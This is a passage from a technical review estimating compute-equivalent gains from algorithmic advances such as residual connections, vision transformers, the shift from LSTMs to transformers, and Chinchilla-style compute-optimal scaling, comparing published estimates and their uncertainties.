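In the 18-layer network, the shortcuts sped up early training but hardly changed the final error. In the 34-layer network, they reduced the final error by 3.5 percentage points. Training the 34-layer network without shortcuts for three times as long did not close this gap, so the compute-equivalent gain over that network is above three, and may be undefined if no amount of training would close the gap. A network without shortcuts but with a different shape might have needed less compute to reach the same error.

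Shortcuts made it practical to train a network with 152 layers. It used 11.3 billion operations per image, fewer than the 15.3 billion of VGG-16, which has 16 layers and no shortcuts. Its top-5 error was 4.49%, compared with 7.1% for the best VGG result. However, on a smaller set of images, a ResNet with 1,202 layers did worse than one with 110. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

Yet when Hernandez and Brown trained ResNet-50, the 50-layer ResNet, to AlexNet's accuracy, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.2, about half of GoogLeNet's gain. The target was too easy for the extra depth to justify the compute it used. ResNet-50 can reach a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, while their AlexNet stopped at 79.1%. AlexNet is therefore not a usable reference at the higher accuracy, and the 2.2 figure doesn't measure how much compute an older design would need to reach it. The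 AlexNet-level figures also include part of the contribution of residual connections in the gains of later record holders, because both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use them.

### A fit to about a hundred models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided a single target by fitting a formula to published results from about a hundred ImageNet models. They took at most three models from each paper and estimated each one's training compute from its design or from the hardware time it used. Their formula for accuracy P, the share of photographs for which the first guess is right, is

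P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Compute and data are measured as multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies a compute part by a data part, so a shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute is available. For accurate models, the formula is close to an ordinary scaling law in which one part of the error falls with compute and another with data, except that both parts also fall with the calendar year, which represents better methods.

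The halving time can be calculated from the numbers in C. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of better methods adds 0.159, so a year of progress is worth about 1.5 doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the halving time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The yearly improvement in the use of data, 0.019, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

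They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate a separate rate for each year. Their result therefore can't show whether progress was smooth or came in jumps.

The same formula can divide the credit for an improvement among compute, data and algorithms, but each one's share depends on the order in which they change. Suppose accuracy starts at 60% and would rise to 75% with better algorithms alone, to 70% with more compute alone, and to 80% with both. Better algorithms add 15 points if they come first but only 10 if they come second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives algorithms 12.5 of the 20 points and compute the other 7.5.

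On this basis, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and compute for 35%, with no change in the data. From ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much larger model from 2022, the shares are 34% for algorithms, 41% for compute and 25% for data. Epoch AI puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

The formula behind these shares includes the year a model appeared but nothing about its design, so the shares do not measure the value of any particular invention. The 65% is the effect of about three years of average progress, and it would be the same for any other model with the same date, compute and data.

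### Why the two halving times differ

Erdil and Besiroglu think an AlexNet-level target makes progress look slow, because even old methods can soon reach it as compute grows. Their estimated halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure is so short because old methods may never reach 88%. In their formula, the accuracy of 2012 methods trained on AlexNet's photographs levels off at about 86% however much compute is used, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined above that level.

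This explains why very hard targets give extreme results, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between nine and 16 months. AlexNet's first guess was right for about 63% of photographs, and at a similar target of 60%, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is about half that of Hernandez and Brown. Hernandez and Brown also roughly checked the gain at ResNet-50's accuracy and found it was tenfold over four years, or a halving time of 17 months.

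Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that retrained old networks benefit from modern software libraries that weren't available for the original published results. But a faster library normally leaves the number of operations unchanged, so this should matter mainly for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from hardware time.

The two studies also used different samples. Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations and models found by automated design search, presumably including EfficientNet, the last record-holder in the other study.

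The difference may also be due to chance, since 16 months is well inside the interval of four to 25 months. Over seven years, a halving time of nine months compounds to a gain of about 650 times, compared with the 44 times that Hernandez and Brown measured. Halving times of four months and 25 months would give gains of about two million times and 10 times, respectively.

Both studies describe image classifiers from roughly the decade after AlexNet, and more recent work has not settled the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* searched many kinds of tests for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and again found a very wide range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still uses the nine-month figure for computer vision as one of four estimates of efficiency progress, with a weight of one-sixth.

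### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The transformer is a network design from language processing in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to photographs by cutting each one into small square patches and treating the patches like words. A vision transformer has to learn from examples most of the useful assumptions built into a convolutional network, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together.

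Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. But when Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer on JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million images, it reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet after 680 core-days of training on Google's TPU chips. BiT-L, a large ResNet pretrained on the same collection, had reached 87.54% after 9,900 core-days, nearly 15 times as many.

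Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that the training schedule, the optimiser and other settings also affect such comparisons. In their controlled study, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same performance. Most of the 15-fold difference therefore probably came from something other than the architecture.

Even the smaller advantage was over ResNets, a 2015 design, and newer convolutional networks were stronger competitors. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that an updated convolutional network matched or beat similarly sized models of one type of vision transformer after both had trained on a larger version of ImageNet. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolutional and transformer designs and scored 88.56%. The largest vision transformer from 2020 had scored 88.55% after training on 23 times as many images.

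Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then gave a convolutional design a similar budget to the best vision transformers. They used NFNet, which dates from about the same time as the first vision transformers, and changed only simple settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. They trained it on a collection of about four billion labelled images and estimated how long published vision transformers would take on the same type of chip:

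| Network | Type | Training time (thousand TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45 |

At this scale, switching to a vision transformer saves little or no training compute. The comparison is approximate because it counts hardware time instead of operations and the vision transformers were trained on a slightly smaller dataset. Smith and colleagues also optimised their networks for this chip and note that the networks run less well on others. Still, these results don't support the common belief that convolutional networks fall behind when given web-scale data.

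The best reported NFNet accuracy without extra data was 86.8%, 3.5 points below the result in the table. Anyone who compared that older figure with a vision transformer trained on billions of images would have credited the architecture with gains that a convolutional network could also get from more data and compute.

Changes to training can also save as much compute as the new architecture first seemed to save. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) kept the vision transformer but trained it on images of varying resolution, dropped some of the patches and packed several images into each input sequence. This model needed a quarter of the compute to match the best standard vision transformer in the comparison, mainly because it could process many more images per unit of compute.

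## From LSTMs to transformers

In the years before 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, most commonly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which soon replaced recurrent networks in language modelling. Published estimates of its compute-equivalent gain over older designs range from about 7-fold to about 350-fold. The scaling laws behind the highest estimate can also give 3,600-fold, depending on which network's compute one holds fixed.

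### How each network passes information along a text

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time. Between tokens it keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Each new token changes the memory as follows:

1. The network combines the token with its own output from the previous step.
2. From this combination it calculates candidate values for the memory and three gates. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1.
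3. The forget gate multiplies the old memory. A gate value near 0 erases an entry, and a value near 1 keeps it.
4. The input gate multiplies the candidate values, and the network adds the result to the memory.
5. The output gate sets how much of each memory entry goes into the new output. The network uses this output to predict the next token and carries it over to the next step.

The change to the memory in steps 3 and 4 is

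new memory = f × old memory + i × g

where f is the forget gate, i is the input gate and g stands for the candidate values. The multiplication is entry by entry.

Suppose a text begins "The dogs that my sister left at the kitchen door", and the next word should be "are" rather than "is". The LSTM can predict this only if its memory still holds some trace of the plural "dogs" after eight updates. In a long document the trace may have to last through thousands of updates, and the memory stays the same size however long the text is.

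A transformer has no running memory. Its layers use attention, which connects each token directly to all the earlier ones:

1. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives one score per token.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
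4. It averages the values using these weights and passes the average on to the rest of the layer.

If "dogs" gets a large weight, the information that it is plural reaches the end of the sentence in one step, however far apart the words are. The drawback is the number of token pairs to compare. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that number but only doubles the work for an LSTM.

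### Faster training and lower loss

Transformers have an advantage over LSTMs in both time and compute. An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, because each step needs the previous step's output. A transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once, because the whole text is already known. Sanderson and colleagues note that the number of operations that must happen one after another grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network but stays constant in self-attention. This saves a great deal of time on GPUs during training, but a trained transformer still writes new text one token at a time.

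The transformer's compute-equivalent gain counts only its lower loss for the same number of operations. It excludes the advantage of processing tokens in parallel, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. Sanderson and colleagues call parallel processing the transformer's key benefit and then estimate the transformer's gain in FLOP, but a network could have either advantage without the other.

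The time saved probably also led developers to use more compute, because nobody starts an LSTM training run that would take years. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low because the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively.

### Estimates from published results

Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with older translation systems and reported the compute used to train each. Sanderson and colleagues used these figures to estimate that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50. In one comparison, the best older system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the smaller of two transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of 23. In another, the larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and did about as well as an older system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52.

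The older system in the comparison that gave 52 was an ensemble of convolutional networks (several networks whose predictions the researchers combined), not an LSTM. Using an ensemble tends to raise the ratio, because its training compute includes every member and each extra member usually improves the result only slightly. On the other hand, the transformers did as well as or better than the older systems, so a comparison at exactly equal quality could have given a higher ratio. The range of 20 to 50 is a reasonable rough figure for translation at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it isn't a measurement of the change from LSTMs to transformers.

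Ho and colleagues got a lower figure from their statistical fit, in which one constant lowers the loss of every transformer. Their sample contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent. In the first version of their paper, they found that the transformer lowered the reducible loss by 4.6%, which they converted into a gain of 7.2 at a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference has a reduction of 5.4% and a gain of 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Its conclusion still gives a range of 3 to 46, apparently left over from the first.

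A 4.6% reduction in loss equals a sevenfold increase in compute only if loss falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly as C^−0.024. This exponent is much smaller than in most scaling laws. One likely reason is that the fits generally leave out the irreducible loss, so they treat the unpredictable part of the text as something more compute could remove, which makes the curve look flatter.

The fit probably underestimates the transformer's contribution. It attributes steady progress to the calendar year, and since every transformer dates from 2017 or later, the yearly trend can include part of the transformer's effect. Ho and colleagues tried to check the trend using only non-transformer models, but the result was too noisy to use. The 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative value means methods got worse.

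Ho and colleagues' main formula also gives all architectures the same scaling exponents, so it leaves hardly any room for a gain that grows with compute. In the published version, the gain is 8.4 at 10²² FLOP and 9.6 at 10²⁵. They also tested formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. We therefore can't tell from their data whether the transformer shifted the loss curve or made it steeper.

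The length of the test passages also matters, and Ho and colleagues did not control for it. They note, citing Kaplan and colleagues (2020), that transformers may be better suited to long contexts than recurrent networks. A test with more than 1,000 tokens of context could therefore show a larger gain than one with short passages.

Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, but neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives that figure as its own estimate. The figure probably comes from a result that both versions quote from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, with 61 times less compute. The two systems are three years apart, so the ratio may include other improvements in translation from that period.

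### Small LSTMs and transformers trained side by side

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained LSTMs and transformers on C4, a collection of web text, using the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The researchers trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in their ablations, so that no run would stop too early.

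For the LSTM, they started from the settings of Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who had carefully tuned LSTM language models in 2017, and changed those settings where it helped. For example, they removed dropout, which is useful when training text is scarce but made the LSTM worse here. Removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also used one layer of LSTM units instead of two, because one layer did better at every size they tried.

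The team tuned the learning rate the same way for both types. At each of 11 network widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs with 5% of the recommended amount of text. They then fitted a separate formula for each type, linking the best learning rate to network size, and used it to set the rate in the full runs.

To find the scaling laws, they took the lowest loss that each type reached at each amount of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

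LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Doubling the compute lowers the LSTM's reducible loss by 4.5% and the transformer's by 6.2%. If these trends held at every scale, they would cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The larger figure may depend on extrapolation. According to the fit, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower loss, but their largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the approximation C ≈ 6ND.

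They then extended the lines to the budgets of notable models. The resulting figures compare the LSTM with an early-style transformer, which lacks four refinements made after 2017 and divides its compute according to the rule of Kaplan and colleagues. The gain is about 77-fold for 2017 budgets and 352-fold for 2023 budgets. They put the 2023 budget at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and assume that budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, which would make the 2017 budget about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

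| Source | Comparison | Method | Compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Transformers and other language models | Statistical fit | 10²⁵ | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3–45.7) |
| Ho and colleagues, published version | Transformers and other language models | Statistical fit | 10²⁵ | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3–34.5) |
| Hernandez and Brown | Transformer and Seq2Seq | Equal performance in translation | | 61 |
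| Sanderson and colleagues | Transformers and older translation systems | Published training costs | about 10¹⁹ | 20–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern transformer and LSTM | Experiment, loss of 5.3 | about 10¹⁵ | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern transformer and LSTM | Fitted lines, loss of 4.4 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Early-style transformer and LSTM | Extrapolation | about 3 × 10¹⁸ | 77 |
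| Gundlach and colleagues | Early-style transformer and LSTM | Extrapolation | 1.3 × 10²² | 352 |

For budgets typical of the transformer's first years, the translation results and the extrapolated language-model result give savings factors between 20 and 77. These agree fairly closely for such different methods, though all the methods have flaws. At around 10²² FLOP the estimates differ far more. The published statistical fit gives 8.4, and the extrapolated experiment gives 352. Most of this 42-fold difference comes from an assumption about slopes. The statistical fit gives both architectures the same slope, while the extrapolation extends a difference in slope measured on very small networks.

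### Two answers from the same fits

Because the two fits have different slopes, the gain depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The following figures are calculated from the published fits, and Gundlach and colleagues do not report them. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fits predict a reducible loss of 1.31 for the LSTM and 0.76 for the modern transformer.

Take first an LSTM trained with that budget. The transformer reaches the same reducible loss of 1.31 with

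(86.2 / 1.31)^(1/0.093) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

so the gain is about 365. If the transformer has the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, an LSTM needs

(39.7 / 0.757)^(1/0.067) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

to match its loss, and the gain is about 3,600.

Small changes in the exponents move both answers a lot. An exponent printed as 0.067 could be anything from 0.0665 to 0.0675, and the table shows the effect of this rounding. It also shows what happens if the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger. The change in the gap comes entirely from the LSTM's exponent, and the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays the same.

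| Calculation at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | LSTM's compute fixed | Transformer's compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents as printed | 365 | 3,600 |
| Both exponents moved within their rounding | 217–609 | 1,590–8,230 |
| Gap between exponents changed by 25% | 136–975 | 500–39,000 |

The match between 365 and the published 352 seems to be a coincidence. The published figure is for the early-style transformer, whose fit is L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089 when its compute is divided well. That transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 230 with the LSTM's compute fixed and about 1,400 with the transformer's compute fixed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a further factor of 3.7 to the later improvement in dividing compute, and 352 × 3.7 is about 1,300, which is close to 1,400. They therefore appear to have calculated 352 with the transformer's compute fixed, even though their formal definition of the gain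 fixes the older method's compute.

The lower figure is the relevant one for estimating how little compute a transformer would need to replace a given LSTM, and the higher one for estimating how much compute it would have taken to build a 2023 model out of LSTMs.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a claim about LSTMs at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP extrapolates their trend by five orders of magnitude. The estimate of 3,600 extrapolates it by almost nine, to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate of 365 fixes the LSTM's compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the transformer trend needs to hold only up to 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is one reason 365 is the safer estimate.

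Gundlach and colleagues got a range of 485 to 35,860 for the total gain when they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, the same 25% test gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million.

The wider range is less informative because it includes curves that don't fit the experimental results. If the LSTM's exponent rises from 0.067 to 0.0735 and the coefficient stays at 39.7, the predicted reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP drops from 3.4 to 2.6. The researchers measured losses in that region and would have noticed such a difference. The narrower range fits those measurements but still covers a factor of 74.

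The statistical error of the fits is small by comparison. The 95% intervals for the exponents extend at most 0.001 in either direction, although the LSTM's points lie further from a straight line than the transformer's. These intervals measure how well a line fits the points, given the settings Gundlach and colleagues chose. They expect more of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data.

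Tuning is the most serious of these, because better settings for large LSTMs could make the LSTM's line steeper and remove much of the gain. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues (2024) found with the same tokenizer and slightly different text. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and have no comparable check for a large one.

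Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training rule, was inherently worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam. Later work with suitable settings found only a small difference.

As the networks got wider, the transformers gained one layer for every 16 units of width, while the LSTMs kept a single layer. Each network stores a table with a list of numbers for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, which has a width of 384, this table takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the layer that carries information along the text. In the largest transformer, the table takes up less than half of the parameters.

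This weakens the extrapolation because the token table grows in proportion to an LSTM's width, while the recurrent part grows with the square of the width. An LSTM wide enough to use 10²² FLOP sensibly would have a far larger share of its parameters in the recurrent part than any network in the experiment. Its loss might fall faster or slower than the fitted line predicts, and the experiment gives little indication of which. The finding that a second layer made small LSTMs worse may also not hold for large ones.

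Some of the setup may have disadvantaged the transformer instead. Sequences of 128 tokens leave little room for long-range connections, where attention should help most. But the LSTM's gradients reached back only 32 tokens, a setting from the older recipe, so it had no direct way to learn which information to keep for longer than that.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. Gundlach et al. cite Hestness et al. (2017) and Bansal et al. (2022), which found that scaling exponents changed little between architectures. If that also held for LSTMs and transformers, the gain would be roughly constant across scales and the figures in the hundreds would be wrong. Epoch AI raises a related objection, that the gain might depend on scale more in some ranges than in others. The scaling lines for the two architectures could diverge between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP and run parallel afterwards.

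The experiment is good evidence that transformers needed several times less compute than LSTMs at small scale and that this advantage was growing with scale. A gain by a factor of several tens is plausible at 2017 compute budgets, because the extrapolation is short and the translation results are similar. A gain by a factor of hundreds or thousands at 2023 budgets assumes that the LSTM scaling trend continued that far, which nobody has checked.

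### Evidence from speech

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared the two designs earlier, on speech. It studied networks that learn to predict upcoming audio from the preceding audio, much as a language model predicts the next token. According to *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), the networks' loss followed power laws similar to those for text.

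Gundlach and colleagues cite this work for finding that transformers have a steeper scaling law than LSTMs, and Sanderson and colleagues cite it for finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale. The two findings are consistent, since a steeper line that starts out worse must eventually cross the other. They also match the text experiment, where the fitted lines cross at about 10¹³ FLOP.

Sanderson and colleagues attribute the LSTM's early lead to the fact that comparing every pair of tokens, as transformers do, takes too much computation when little is available. This can only be part of the explanation, because the number of comparisons depends on the length of the text, and a small network can train on short passages as easily as a large one.

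Speech is a useful independent check because the data are so different from text. The speech results support a difference in slope, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the gain for language models, because an exponent depends on the data as well as the network. Even for transformers trained on text, Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 and note that Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 using a different tokenizer and different data.

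### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

If the LSTM gained less from added compute because it reads text through a running memory, any recurrent network should fall further behind the transformer as compute grows. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a newer recurrent design, the xLSTM, at compute budgets for which there is no data on the classic LSTM. Its memory cell, the mLSTM, can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, as in an ordinary LSTM.

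Beck and colleagues trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers in the style of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The models had between 80 million and seven billion parameters, and the training runs used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Both designs were trained on the same filtered web text with the same recipe. The common approximation C ≈ 6ND leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, so they counted each design's operations in detail.

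The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every budget in the comparison. This range includes the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the classic LSTM. Recurrence alone therefore does not explain why a classic LSTM would have done worse than a transformer at that budget.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the xLSTM leads because, with the same compute budget, the best xLSTM is larger than the best transformer. When they plotted the best models of both designs by size and loss, the points fell close to a single line, so models of the same size did about equally well with either design. But the recurrent step takes less compute than attention, which leaves more for additional layers or greater width.

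This advantage would be smaller with shorter training sequences. The main runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times as long as those in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues. When Beck and colleagues increased the length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer size for a given compute budget fell markedly because attention used more of the compute, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed.

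The result calls for caution because the researchers developed the xLSTM themselves and adapted the shared training recipe from one they had used for it, so the transformers may have been less well tuned. They also compared only loss, not performance on practical tasks. Beck and colleagues mention an earlier study by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which other designs whose compute grows with text length in the same way as the xLSTM's did about as well as transformers, but no better. Even that weaker result would show that a network can scale well without standard attention.

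The xLSTM is not evidence that the classic LSTM would have kept up with the transformer, because it has a different memory cell and benefits from years of experience in training large transformers. Like a transformer, it also alternates layers that pass information between tokens with layers that process each token separately. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the classic LSTM and the transformer, and none of the experiments isolates them. Calling the gain of 77 or 352 the value of attention is misleading because those figures compare two complete designs, and a better recurrent network might have delivered much of the same saving.

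## Compute-optimal scaling: from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The change from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's altered how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text, but not the transformer's architecture. Ho and colleagues estimate that this cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the day, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 for a typical 2023 budget. At the larger budget of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the same equations give a factor of about 11 if its developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. They didn't, and the network they trained implies a factor of about three.

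### Two rules for dividing a budget

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into a larger network:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a network 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The argument was that larger networks learn more from each token, so compute is best used to train a very large network and stop long before its loss levels off.

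Developers built larger networks. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and MT-NLG, two years later, had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the rule by training more than 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways. One was to train networks of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and note which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Another was to fix nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and vary the size of the network within each. The loss traced a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

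L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The Chinchilla paper's three estimates of the exponent relating optimal parameter count to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below Kaplan's 0.73. Parameters and training tokens should therefore each grow by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula also gives the lowest loss that a budget can buy. If a developer divides C in the best way, the reducible loss is

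L − 1.69 = (5.4 × 10¹⁹/C)^0.154

Turned round, this says how much compute a well-divided run needs to reach any given loss, which is all that a compute-equivalent gain requires.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

To test their rule at full size, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

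Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost all tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. It is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it takes much less compute to run.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training a smaller network on more text. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute. It also had a newer optimiser, a more precise copy of its parameters during training, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter network, the changes to the optimiser and precision clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues also put less weight on tests of plain text prediction, because a network trained on four times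 as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

A smaller experiment in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, avoids most of these problems. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla rule about 2.9 billion. When two networks close to these sizes were trained with the same settings, the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

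Neither experiment gives a compute-equivalent gain, because both compare loss at equal compute instead of the compute needed to reach the same loss. According to the formula, no network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large it was, because the data term alone would be 0.251 and Chinchilla's whole reducible loss is 0.247.

### Why Kaplan's rule favoured large networks

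Later researchers, including Porian and colleagues (2024) and Pearce and Song (2024), worked out why the older rule was wrong. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the causes as small networks, the omission of embedding parameters and a fixed-length warm-up.

The embedding parameters are the entries in the token table, which makes up most of a small network but little of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. One of their small networks, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. One of their largest had 1.3 billion outside and 0.2 billion in it. The large network is about 3,400 times the size of the small one by Kaplan's count, but about 230 times by a full count (calculated from the published shapes). Fitting a slope to Kaplan's count makes the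 best network size seem to grow faster with compute than it does, though the distortion fades as networks get larger.

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps for nearly every run. At their usual batch size, that is about 1.6 billion tokens, more than a network of 50 million parameters should be trained on in total under the 20-to-1 rule. Small networks therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This inflated the amount of text that small compute budgets seemed to need, so the need for text appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

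Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a related explanation, based on how the learning rate falls after its initial rise. Kaplan and colleagues typically planned each run for about 130 billion tokens and used the losses partway through as the results of shorter training. At those points the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than if the run had been planned to end there. This also makes short training look less effective than it is.

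The data also have some curvature. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the slopes differed. Many of Kaplan's networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't correct for the curvature, and they acknowledge that even their own rule may give networks that are too large at very high compute budgets.

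### How the gain changes with compute

Gundlach and colleagues turned the two rules into a CEG function, taking the Chinchilla formula as true. For Kaplan's rule they used

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

and the resulting gain is

f(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

At large budgets, the second term in the brackets, the loss from limited text, dominates because Kaplan's rule increases the amount of text so slowly as compute grows. Reducible loss then falls roughly as C^−0.076 instead of C^−0.154, so the gain grows with about the square root of compute.

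The result is less definite than the equation suggests, because the compute in Kaplan's rule is a theoretical minimum that assumes very small batches. A real run takes twice as much compute at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommend as a compromise between time and compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the full budget into the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues apparently halved it first, since half of 10²¹ FLOP gives 4.6 billion parameters, close to the 4.7 billion they report, while the full amount gives 7.7 billion. The table shows the gain both ways. Except for the 3.7, the figures are calculated from the published equations.

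| Budget under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain, full budget in the rule | Gain, half the budget in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 11 | 5.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues also give a simplified version of the equation for large budgets, but at 10²³ FLOP it yields a gain of 3.0, compared with 7.3 from the full equation.

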